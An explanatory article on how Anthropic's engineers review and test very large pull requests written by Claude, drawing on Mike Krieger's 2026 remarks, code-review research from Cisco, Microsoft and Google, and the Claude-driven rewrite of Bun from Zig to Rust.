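# How Anthropic's engineers review very large pull requests written by Claude

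## What did Mike Krieger say in February 2026?

Engineers at Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude family of large language models, use Claude to write software, including Anthropic's own products. Programmers at most companies do code review, checking one another's code before it goes into use. Claude writes code faster than the engineers can read it, so Anthropic has moved much of the checking to automated tests and to Claude itself, and its engineers have had to decide what they still need to read.

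Mike Krieger spoke with Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, at the Cisco AI Summit on 3 February 2026. Krieger co-founded Instagram and at the time led Anthropic Labs, which builds Anthropic's experimental products. He said that engineers, especially on the Labs team, regularly send one another pull requests of 2,000 to 3,000 lines. A pull request is a set of code changes that an engineer submits for others to check before it joins the shared code.

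*‘Claude Writing Claude’* (Singh, 2026) quotes Krieger as saying "Claude is being written by Claude". ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* gives the line as "Claude is now writing Claude". Krieger told Patel that for most products at Anthropic, the code was "effectively 100% just Claude writing", and that the company had "created all the right scaffolds around it to let us trust it". He did not list the scaffolds. The only check ITPro quotes him describing is Claude, prompted to review his pull requests adversarially.

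Krieger also defended a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025 Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. "People thought it was crazy," Krieger told Patel eleven months later.

### What the press added

Several reports of the talk describe Anthropic's engineers as overseers who verify what Claude writes. These descriptions are the journalists' own words, not quotations. Singh wrote that developers now "guide, review, and approve what the system produces". According to The Hans India's *As AI Writes Anthropic’s Code, Engineers Redefine Their Role*, engineers "carefully review, validate and approve" the output before anyone merges it. *The Era of Autonomous Development* (2026), an article on an AI news site, includes a table showing the programmer's role changing from "Writer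 / Builder" to "Architect / Auditor".

Cisco hosts the session under the title *Enterprise & AI* and published two summaries of it. Neither summary describes engineers as overseers or verifiers, and neither do the quotations in ITPro. The closest match is Cisco's paraphrase, in its newsroom recap, that human focus is moving to "product vision, architecture, and decision-making". The longer summary, on Cisco's blog, quotes Krieger on software as "a living, breathing system" and doesn't mention pull requests.

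Krieger was quoted as saying that Anthropic had built enough around the code to trust it. Saying that engineers "verify" 3,000-line changes would give a different impression, because to verify code is to establish that it works as intended, and readers will picture somebody reading all 3,000 lines. Krieger later said outright, in ShiftMag's *Instagram’s Co-Founder Says He Doesn’t Review Every Line of Code Anymore*, that he does not read every line of a pull request.

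Several sources also got Krieger's job title wrong. Singh, The Hans India and Cisco's recap call him chief product officer, the post he held before Labs, and Cisco's session page gives the new title in its heading and the old one in his biography. The difference matters because a chief product officer would be speaking for the engineering of every product, while the head of Labs works most closely with a group that starts products from nothing, where large blocks of new code are ordinary. Singh added that the big pull requests "are not drafts or experiments", which is an odd claim about a group that builds experimental products.

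The story changed in two other ways as it spread. Krieger said "most products", but Singh wrote "nearly all of Anthropic's code" and The Hans India wrote almost all of the "internal codebase". *The Era of Autonomous Development* also credits him with saying that Anthropic had to rebuild its merge queue, the system that lines up finished changes and adds them to the shared code in order, but he said that in a 2025 interview, Lenny's Podcast's *Mike Krieger*.

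### From request to release

Most of this code comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the company released as a research preview in February 2025. Claude Code edits the programmer's files directly, runs programs, reads the error messages and tries again, whereas a chatbot returns code as text for the user to copy.

Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code for a way to pin a conversation to the top of a list. Claude Code finds the relevant files, adds a field to the database, changes the server and the screen to use it, and writes tests. It works on a branch, a separate copy of the shared code, so its mistakes don't affect anyone else. It saves the work in one or more steps, called commits, and opens a pull request.

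The reviewer then sees the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. A line that Claude has altered appears twice, once as removed and once as added. A "2,000-line" pull request can therefore mean 2,000 new lines or 1,000 altered ones, and none of the reports of Krieger's talk makes clear which he meant.

Once a pull request is open, a continuous integration system builds the software and runs its tests automatically, and human or automated reviewers leave comments. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, lists the usual interruptions: failed tests, a review with six comments, or a conflict with someone else's change to the same lines. On the Claude Code team, an agent commonly handles these, so the author may return to find the pull request already updated.

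Some parts of a codebase have a code owner, a person who must approve any change to them. Once a pull request has the required checks and approvals, someone merges it into the shared code. Users may still not see the change, because engineers can put new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on for chosen users without a new release. If the code causes problems, engineers can switch it off or revert the change, which removes it from the shared code.

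Krieger didn't list his scaffolds, but they probably resembled the arrangement Wang (2026) described in October in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The blogger paddo (2026) summarises it as a series of layers in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. Claude runs the tests and the build before anyone else looks, and a second instance of Claude reads the diff without the first one's working context. Further agents then review every pull request for bugs, a separate pass looks for security problems, and a classifier sorts the change by risk. An open security finding or a failed required test blocks the merge. However, Wang's description came eight months after Krieger's talk and concerns a different team.

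### How much of the code does Claude write?

Krieger's "effectively 100%" is one of at least ten figures that people have given since 2025 for the share of Anthropic's code written by AI. Others come from his interview on Lenny's Podcast, Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026), Claude Code head Boris Cherny's interview with The Pragmatic Engineer (2026), and an interview by the programmer Simon Willison. The rest come from two documents with more careful definitions, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

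| Date | Who gave the figure | Claude's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Krieger, on Lenny's Podcast | over half, "probably over 70%" | pull requests |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | nearer 50% | merged lines, company average |
| January 2026 | Cherny, in Nolan | "pretty much 100%" | code across the company |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson, in Nolan | 70% to 90% | code across the company |
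| February 2026 | Krieger, in ITPro | "effectively 100%" | code for most products |
| March 2026 | Cherny, on The Pragmatic Engineer | about 80% | code across the company, on average |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | over 80% | lines merged to production |
| Before June 2026 | Anthropic's leadership, as cited by Anthropic | 90% or more | code including scripts and experiments |
| July 2026 | Anthropic employee, to Willison | 65% | product engineering pull requests landed by one agent, Claude Tag |
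| October 2026 | paddo | about 90% | code of Claude Code |

Differences in the last column account for much of the spread. *When AI builds itself* explains the gap between 80% and 90% in a footnote. The leadership's estimate includes scripts and experimental code, much of which is never merged, while the measured figure covers only lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The two figures can both be true. Hypothetically, if Claude wrote 800 of 1,000 merged lines and another 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, it would have written 80% of the merged code and 90% of all the code.

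Favaro and Clark add that the narrow count of "over 80%" is conservative for two reasons. Anthropic's system for attributing lines misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include code that other programs generate automatically, so people did not write all of them. The article does not describe how the attribution works, and an outsider cannot tell how large either correction should be.

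Krieger's figure is harder to interpret because he gave no method. "Most products" leaves out some products, and presumably also research code and internal infrastructure. Five days before the talk, Nolan reported an estimate of about 90% for Claude Code, and both paddo and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) still put it at roughly 90% in October. Either Krieger did not count Claude Code among "most products", or he rounded about 90% up to "effectively 100%". The measured figure of over 80% is more reliable for the company as a whole.

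Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had already objected to this kind of imprecision in October 2025, just after Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research thought even this overstated the share. It believed that a minority of teams had reached 90% of merged lines and that the company average was closer to 50%. The average would come closer to 90% only if the count included scripts run once.

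That estimate was based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, not on measurement, but it fits the figures Anthropic published later. Favaro and Clark put Claude's share in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026, so 50% in autumn 2025 is about what one would expect. Redwood Research had also asked Anthropic to publish a precise number and explain what it covered. The footnote, published eight months later, partly met that request.

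A second part of the objection applies however one counts AI's share of the code. AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value, so its share can rise while useful output barely increases. A reader replied under the post that this should not happen with merged code at a well-run company, where developers are responsible for the quality of their pull requests. How far that is true depends on how well the company reviews code.

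None of these percentages measures how much of the thinking Claude did. Favaro and Clark describe engineers "directing and reviewing" instead of typing. A change can be 100% Claude's by line count even if a person chose the design, rejected two earlier attempts and asked for every revision.

### How typical is a change of that size?

The best public numbers on size come from Cherny's post of 27 December 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Cherny reported landing 259 pull requests in the previous thirty days. They contained 497 commits, added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, and Claude Code wrote every line.

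That is an average of about 154 added lines per pull request, or roughly 300 counting removed lines. Krieger's range is 13 to 19 times the first figure and seven to ten times the second. Some pull requests could have been much larger than average, but even if every other one had added nothing, only about 20 of the 259 (under 8%) could have added 2,000 lines or more.

Cherny's later remarks support the same conclusion. In January 2026, Nolan reported that Cherny had shipped 22 pull requests on one day and 27 the day before. If each had added 2,000 lines, he would have added 98,000 lines in two days, more than twice his total for the thirty days in December. So pull requests don't become enormous just because Claude writes all the code, since one of its heaviest users was sending many small ones.

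Cherny is one engineer, and he was working on an established product. He removed nearly as many lines as he added, as one would expect of someone reworking an existing program. A Labs team starting a new program mostly adds lines. Company-wide figures don't show which pattern is more common. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer grew 200% in a year, but that could come from more pull requests, larger ones or both.

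Krieger's description is therefore best taken as true of Labs but unproven as a norm for Anthropic. A later example suggests why Labs would work in such large pull requests. In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, he described a Labs project with a couple of hundred thousand lines of Python. Claude Code had found a better way to deploy it, which made rewriting the whole project in TypeScript attractive. If the new version were 200,000 lines long, it would fill eighty pull requests of 2,500 lines each, or about 1,300 of Cherny's average size.

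## Why is a change of 2,000 to 3,000 lines hard to review?

A common rule among programmers is to review no more than about 400 lines of code at a sitting. The pull requests Krieger described are five to seven and a half times that size.

The usual source for the rule is a study that SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, finished at Cisco in May 2006. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace teleconferencing software before it joined the shared code. SmartBear's tool recorded how many lines each review covered, how long it took and how many defects the reviewers logged. SmartBear reported a total of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines in its own summary on CMCrossroads.

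SmartBear judged reviews by defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density dropped sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines, so the company recommended a limit of 200 lines and an absolute maximum of 400. It advised reading no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, because concentration fades. It concluded that a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

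The exact limits are less certain than the general finding. SmartBear had a product to sell, and it did not fully trust the defects logged in its own database. Conley explains in a blog post on the full study that it instead picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. Any code change prompted by the review counted as a defect, however small. The study also did not assign review sizes at random, so the large changes may have contained more repetitive code with fewer defects to find. Cisco's developers did not work within the limits that came out of the study. By SmartBear's totals, they averaged 1,280 lines per review, although a few very large reviews could account for much of that.

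### What Microsoft and Google found

*Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, an analysis of 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects, found that the more files a change touched, the smaller the share of comments that were useful to its author. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that the decline became noticeable only at 20 or more files. Turzo and Bosu found that reviews were also less useful when a change added or modified more lines.

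Reviewers also give less useful comments on code that is new to them. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that developers found only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. When a Labs team starts a program from scratch, the code is new to every reviewer.

Google's engineers rarely face the problem, because they keep changes small. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on logs of 9 million changes that Google's developers reviewed between January 2014 and July 2016, 12 interviews, and a survey of 44 engineers. The median change modified 24 lines, so a 2,500-line pull request is about a hundred times as large. Developers waited a median of less than an hour for first comments on a small change and about five hours on a very large one.

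The average number of comments per change rose with size, to 12.5 at about 1,250 lines, and then fell. Sadowski and colleagues attributed the fall not to tired reviewers but to the automatically generated code and large deletions that the largest changes often contain, which need fewer comments.

### What reviewers do besides finding bugs

Reviewers find fewer bugs than most people expect, even in changes of ordinary size. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top reason for review for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% were about making the code cleaner or easier to read. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logic errors, and only five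 of the 570 comments were about security.

Other studies found similar proportions. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that about 15% of review comments concerned possible defects. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius examined nine industrial and 23 student reviews and found that 75% of the defects did not affect the software's visible behavior. Fixing these defects made the code easier to understand and modify.

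Review also spreads knowledge. The programmers at Microsoft wanted more than one person to know each part of the code, and wanted the team to hear about changes before they happened. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand.

If people catch few serious bugs by reading code, Anthropic's engineers may let fewer extra bugs through than feared when they read less of it, particularly if tests and an automated reviewer also check the code. But an automated reviewer cannot replace a colleague who has read the code and will remember how it works when it breaks.

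Reviewers at Microsoft said the hardest part of a review was understanding the change, and programmers there rated finding defects as the purpose of review that required the most understanding. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers went to ask the author in person in 20% to 40% of reviews. Asking the author works less well if Claude wrote the code and the engineer who requested it has not read it all.

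To review 2,500 lines well, a reviewer also needs to know a good deal of the code outside them. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) checked 92,042 review comments on AI agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something that already existed elsewhere in the project, such as a function the agent could have reused. The true share is probably higher, since the automatic method missed many references. Such comments were more common in larger projects, and human pull requests showed a similar pattern.

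### How long would 2,500 lines take to read?

The table uses SmartBear's recommended speeds to estimate roughly how long a review would take. The estimates are for one person who reads every line once, at a constant speed, and spends no extra time writing comments or checking the author's corrections.

| Reading speed | One change of 2,500 lines | Three such changes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 lines an hour | 8 hours 20 minutes | 25 hours |
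| 400 lines an hour | 6 hours 15 minutes | 18 hours 45 minutes |
| 500 lines an hour | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| 1,000 lines an hour (too fast, by SmartBear's account) | 2 hours 30 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes |

Reviewing one such change would take most of a working day, split into seven sittings if the reviewer kept to 400 lines at a time. If three arrived every day, a team would need two or three full-time reviewers. By comparison, developers at Google spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review, and Czerwonka and colleagues gave a figure of six hours.

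The real times could be shorter, because not every line needs the same attention. Suppose 500 of the 2,500 lines are in generated files that nobody reads, and 1,000 are tests that the reviewer reads at 800 lines an hour. The tests take 1 hour 15 minutes, and the other 1,000 lines, at 400 an hour, take 2 hours 30 minutes. The total falls from 6 hours 15 minutes to 3 hours 45 minutes, but three such changes still take more than 11 hours.

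Claude's pull requests may well contain a lot of test code. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, classified a sample of merged Claude Code pull requests and found that 18.8% added or changed tests as one of their purposes, compared with 4.5% of human ones. These are shares of pull requests, so they don't show how many of the lines were tests. Hurrying through tests is also risky, because a test that checks the wrong thing can make faulty code look sound.

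Rounds of corrections would make the times longer. The Chromium project, which develops the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, warns that reviewers generally need to refamiliarise themselves with a change after each round. SmartBear's speeds come from people reading one another's code in 2006, and Claude's code might be quicker to read because its style is consistent, or slower because no colleague can explain the reasoning behind it.

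### How much has the volume grown?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that code output per engineer had grown by 200%, meaning it had tripled. The company said that review had become a bottleneck. Its customers described the same problem and told it that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely.

In a June article, Anthropic gave a larger figure, reporting that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the same article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. The two baselines can't both give exactly eight, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, but the difference is probably small.

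The threefold and eightfold increases are compatible because they cover different periods. If output tripled between March 2025 and March 2026, it must have grown by a further factor of about 2.7 in the months before and after combined for the total increase to be eightfold. Anthropic did not define "code output" in March, so the two figures may also measure slightly different things.

Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would without any AI. Anthropic thought this estimate was also somewhat too high.

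Line count is a better measure of review work than of productivity. A reviewer who reads the whole diff has to read unnecessary functions as well as useful ones, so code that adds little to productivity can still take a lot of work to review.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If that part took a share *p* of the original time and now runs *s* times as fast, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

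Suppose a change used to take ten hours, eight for writing and two for review, and Claude makes the writing eight times as fast. Writing now takes one hour and review still takes two, so the whole process takes three hours and is only 3.3 times as fast. Review has grown from a fifth of the time to two thirds. Even if writing took no time at all, the two hours of review would limit the gain to a factor of five.

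Anthropic invoked the law in June when it said that human code review had become a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company. Review times at other companies give a rough idea of how severe the bottleneck could be. An engineer who spent Google's average of 3.2 hours a week on review would need 25.6 hours to read eight times as much code at the same speed, and one who spent six hours would need 48.

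Anthropic has not published how many hours its engineers spent on review before or after the increase. But each merged line must get less human attention than it did in 2024, unless engineers did very little review then or spend most of the week on it now.

### Do others see the same thing?

Salesforce reported similar trouble after much smaller growth. *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati, January 2026) reports that AI tools had increased the company's code volume by about 30%. Pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, and reviews took longer each quarter. At Microsoft, reviewers' comments became noticeably less useful once a change reached 20 files.

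Meanwhile, the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or even fell. Appajodu and Boyapati took this as a sign that people were no longer meaningfully engaging with those changes. That is plausible, though the largest changes could also have contained more generated code. They published no figures for the delays or the reviewing time, and they were introducing an internal review tool built to solve the problem.

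There is far more public data on agents' pull requests. Many researchers use AIDev, which contains 932,791 of them from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Ehsani, Al Mujahid and Pathak (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied about 33,000 pull requests by five coding agents. The ones that maintainers did not merge tended to be larger and touch more files, and they often failed the project's automatic checks. Destefanis and colleagues found that larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent they studied, according to Farrag's summary of the research.

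Size may not cause the rejections. A large change often involves a harder task, and more code gives the tests more chances to fail. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) cites earlier work that linked acceptance to the size of the change, the contributor's track record and the scale of the project.

Watanabe and colleagues compared 567 Claude Code pull requests with the same number of human ones from the same authors and projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Excessive size was among the reasons for rejection. The Claude Code pull requests date from the tool's first ten weeks, February to April 2025, so their acceptance rate is weak evidence about current models. A later comparison, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), found that Claude had the highest acceptance rate of the agents studied,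 even though people generally used it in larger and more complex projects.

Agents' changes can also be hard to follow, possibly because many have more than one purpose. In the same 2025 study, Watanabe and colleagues found that 39.9% of the Claude Code pull requests they classified had multiple purposes, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. Some of this is good practice, because the most common combinations paired tests with a feature, a bug fix or a reorganisation of the code.

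Many agent pull requests get very little review time. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in its sample were merged within six minutes of being opened. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer can read 40 lines in that time. Some of these changes were probably tiny, and some authors may have read the code before opening the pull request. The median time to merge was 2.2 hours for pull requests that received a review or comment from anyone, including a bot.

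Reviewers now neglect agents' pull requests less often, at least by one measure. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate of about 14% for human pull requests. Agents' pull requests still merged faster than human ones in every month studied. A recorded review does not show how carefully anyone read the code, so reviewers may still be skimming, as Anthropic's customers described.

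### Should engineers split large changes?

Google tells its engineers to split large changes. Its guide *Small CLs* (short for "changelists", Google's term for proposed changes) describes 100 lines as usually reasonable and 1,000 as usually too large. A 200-line change may be fine in one file but too large if it is spread across 50. Google's reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. Chromium advises keeping changes under 500 lines, including tests.

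The main argument against changes this large is that they are hard to understand. A programmer writing on the software blog Public Object (2023) prefers changes of fewer than 100 lines, not counting tests, and describes losing track of how the edits in a large pull request relate to its goal. Splitting a change also lets different people review different parts, and lets a reviewer point out a design mistake before the author builds another 2,000 lines on it.

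Google's guide uses the example of a calculator that needs multiplication and division to show how to divide the work. The engineer could submit one change for each layer of the program, such as the screen or the data model, one for each operation, or one for each combination of a layer and an operation. While the first change awaits review, the engineer can build the next on top of it. Reorganisation of existing code usually goes in a separate change, but tests stay with the code they check.

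The guide acknowledges that splitting a change after writing it can be a lot of work. That matters less if Claude can do the splitting. Cherny's pull requests in December 2025 were mostly small, even though Claude wrote every line.

Splitting does not reduce the total amount of code, though. Cherny's pull requests were each small enough to review properly, but together they added and removed 78,000 lines in thirty days. At 400 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 195 hours to read them all, which is more than a month of full-time work. The added lines alone would take 100 hours.

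There are also good reasons to leave some changes whole. Google acknowledges on another advice page that some features aren't safe to add in parts, although a feature flag can often hide the unfinished parts. Changing the type of input a widely used function accepts may mean editing dozens of files at once. Sadowski and colleagues note that Google exempts large deletions and automated reorganisation from its advice to keep changes small. A reviewer can check the rule behind a uniform edit and a sample of the results much faster than 2,500 lines of differing logic.

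Very small pieces can be hard to judge too. In its adapted copy of Google's guide, SwitchDin asks authors who add a new programming interface to include code that uses it, so that reviewers can see what it is for. Splitting a change can also cause delays. The median review at Google took just under four hours from start to finish, so ten changes reviewed one after another would take about 40 hours at that pace. Building each change on the last avoids much of the waiting, but correcting the first may then require correcting the other nine.

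Salesforce kept large changes whole and altered how reviewers see them. Its tool, Prizm, groups related edits by purpose, for example by putting a server change beside the matching user interface change. Appajodu and Boyapati published no measurements of whether this helps reviewers find more problems.

None of these sources describes an experiment that gave reviewers the same code both whole and in pieces. The case for splitting therefore rests on correlations and experience, but both favour it for ordinary changes to an existing product. The case is weaker for a new Labs program, which has few users to disrupt and whose first parts may make little sense alone. Even there, splitting would let a reviewer question the design early, and the 2,500 lines would be no quicker to read as a single change.

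## How are such changes tested?

Besides code review, a change at Anthropic can go through six kinds of check. No single Anthropic source describes all six, and the evidence for some of them comes only from the Claude Code team. The table uses the earlier example of pinning a conversation to the top of a list to show one fault that each check could catch and one it could miss.

| Check | Could catch | Could miss |
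|---|---|---|
| Tests written with the change | The pin disappears when the user reloads the page | A crash on deleting a pinned conversation, if nobody thought to test it |
| Continuous integration | The new database field breaks search | Damage to anything that no test covers |
| Claude running the program | Another button covers the pin | A failure when the same user has the list open on two devices |
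| Release to Anthropic's staff | People keep pinning conversations by accident | Trouble with an unusual customer setup |
| Gradual rollout | The list loads slowly for heavy users | A fault too rare to appear among the first users |
| Measurement in production | Server errors rise after the release | Pins in the wrong order, which cause no error |

### Checks before the merge

A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. For bug fixes, Anthropic advises its customers to have Claude write the test first, confirm that it fails for the expected reason, and then ask for the fix. This advice is not a description of Anthropic's own routine.

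In The Peterman Pod's *How Anthropic Builds And How Engineering Will Change Soon*, Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, recommended having about 100 times more test code than before, including sample data for everything and stand-ins for databases. He did not say how much test code his own team has. Nobody could closely read that much test code, so engineers would have to trust most of it, as they already do with much of the product code.

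Continuous integration reruns the project's older tests, so it is good at finding damage far from the edited lines, which a reviewer looking only at the diff would probably miss. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Shihipar said that the team invests heavily in continuous integration and aims to have a test for anything that has failed. The tests therefore protect best against faults that somebody has already seen or imagined.

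Claude also runs the program and tries the new feature. In January 2026, InfoQ (2026) quoted Cherny as saying that Claude tests every change he merges into claude.ai/code, the browser version of Claude Code. Claude opens a browser, tries the interface and keeps revising the code until the feature works. Cherny estimated that giving Claude a way to check its work makes the result two to three times better, but he did not explain how he measured this.

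According to Shihipar, anyone who submits a pull request to Claude Code gets back a recording of Claude using the feature. In *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Cherny said that on many mornings he wakes to pull requests that Claude thought of, tested end to end and illustrated with screenshots. Both accounts concern the Claude Code team.

An engineer can watch a recording in far less time than it takes to read 2,500 lines, and can see at once whether Claude built the wrong thing. But the recording shows only the actions Claude tried, on one machine. Claude may also skip this check for small changes. Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, told Willison that the team had softened an instruction to always verify changes to the interface, since correcting a few words on a screen may not justify running the whole program.

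### Checks after the merge

Anthropic's employees then use many new features before customers do. Wu said that a feature must reach a set number of active users, and keep enough of them, before the company releases it to everyone. Some early customers try it too. In *How Anthropic Builds* (Krieger and swyx, 2026), Krieger described a similar process for Labs. His teams build a prototype, release it internally and perhaps offer early access, and they decide every two weeks whether to continue.

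Employees can notice that a feature is confusing or useless, which automated tests rarely catch. They are less likely to find faults that depend on a customer's equipment or data. The numbers Wu described measure popularity rather than correctness, and people may keep using a feature that occasionally loses their work.

The Claude Code team may not leave much time for testing. AI CERTs, summarizing a conference talk by Anthropic's Adam Wolff, reports that the team released Claude Code internally every hour and to customers once each weekday. A fault merged in the afternoon could reach customers the next day unless a feature flag kept the new code off.

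Wolff credited feature flags, close monitoring and automatic rollbacks with making this pace workable, according to a second-hand summary that concerns only Claude Code. Krieger also recommended flags and gradual rollouts, but his detailed examples came from Instagram.

Gradual rollout limits how many people a fault affects, but it can hide rare faults. Suppose a product has a million sessions a day and a fault occurs in one session out of 100,000. If 1% of users have the new code, they account for 10,000 sessions, and there is about a 10% chance that the fault appears that day. After a full release, it would appear about ten times a day. Switching the code off at that point would stop new failures but would not restore data the code had already deleted.

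Krieger said that Labs was moving towards discussing the purpose and trade-offs of a change and then measuring it in real use. For cosmetic changes, his team will "fix forward", correcting problems with further changes instead of trying to prevent them all. He also advised engineers to start measuring before anything goes wrong, so that they have normal numbers to compare against during a failure.

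Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that monitoring had to grow along with the amount of code, which suggests that production monitoring is company-wide, though the details are less clear. In an example Anthropic gives its customers, Claude releases a new version to a trial environment, checks the rate of server errors over five minutes, and restores the old version if necessary. A check like that could catch a sudden crash but would probably miss a slow memory leak or a wrong answer that the server returns without an error.

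Shihipar also mentioned replaying real requests against stand-in databases and deliberately causing failures. He called these parts of a "dream testing environment", so the team may not have them all. He admitted that Anthropic's uptime, the share of time its services work, was not where the company wanted it.

### Krieger's weekend port

Krieger set up a dynamic workflow, a Claude Code feature that runs many agents through repeated steps, to convert the Labs project from Python to TypeScript, and left it running over a weekend. Claude translated the project's couple of hundred thousand lines, checked the result and compared it with the original. The TypeScript version was finished by Monday.

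AI Engineer notes that he did not specify the checks or establish that the two versions behaved identically. He also did not say how many tests there were or how many faults appeared later. Reading 200,000 lines at 400 an hour would take 500 hours, so no one could have read them all over the weekend. The story is good evidence that Claude can produce a working port of this size, but weak evidence about how reliable such a port is.

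### The Bun rewrite

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a much fuller account. In it, Bun's creator describes having Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript, and Claude Code depends on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and memory management mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

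The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The pull request added 1,009,272 lines, roughly 400 times as many as a 2,500-line change. One person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. At the peak, about 64 instances of Claude worked at once. Sumner put the cost at around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Jarred Sumner merged the Rust rewrite of Bun on 14 May, after eleven days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the first translation at about two days. According to Lichtenberg, Cherny gave the time as six days, but the program was not finished by then. devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reported that 99.8% of the tests passed after six days. Sumner was still saying at that point that he would very likely throw the code away.

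Bun's existing tests made the project practical. They were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions, each of which compares a result with an expected one. The number of failing test files fell from 972, nearly a quarter of the total, in the first continuous integration run to 23 two days later.

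Sumner merged the code once every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. He first checked by hand that the tests were really running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Other instances of Claude had reviewed the code as it was written, and Sumner had compared much of it with the original himself.

Even so, by 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and did some necessary work. Rust removes that kind of check from the version it builds for release, so the work was removed too. As a result, a tool that refreshes a web page while a programmer edits it sometimes failed in the release version but not in the debugging version.

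Another regression came from a temporary value that Claude had left in the code. The value reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Even a million assertions are unlikely to catch such a fault if none of them uses enough files.

Nineteen regressions in about a million lines is roughly one per 53,000 lines, which is impressively few. However, the count includes only faults found in the first eight weeks, before the stable release. The Rust version had seen some serious use by then. Claude Code had run on it since 17 June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed".

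After the merge, the Bun team also extended its fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that break it. The fuzzer ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests. The ordinary tests had missed the faults it found, some of which may have come from the Zig original.

Lichtenberg warned businesses against drawing broad lessons from the project, because Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone. An engineer who knew the code less well might not have noticed when the agents went wrong. Sumner spent most of the eleven days monitoring their work and changing their instructions.

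### Why is a port easier to check than a new feature?

When a program is ported, the original can supply the right answers for tests. If *f* is the original and *g* is the port, a computer can choose any input *x*, run both programs and check whether *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). It can do this millions of times without anyone working out what each answer should be.

A new feature has no *f*. Someone must decide, for example, whether a pinned conversation stays at the top after the user archives it. If nobody has decided, Claude has to guess, and no test can show whether it guessed what people wanted.

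Shihipar told Willison that a codebase is a specification, and may be the only copy of it that a company has. He favours rewriting programs if they have good tests. Willison (2026) similarly wrote that Bun's tests could serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program must pass.

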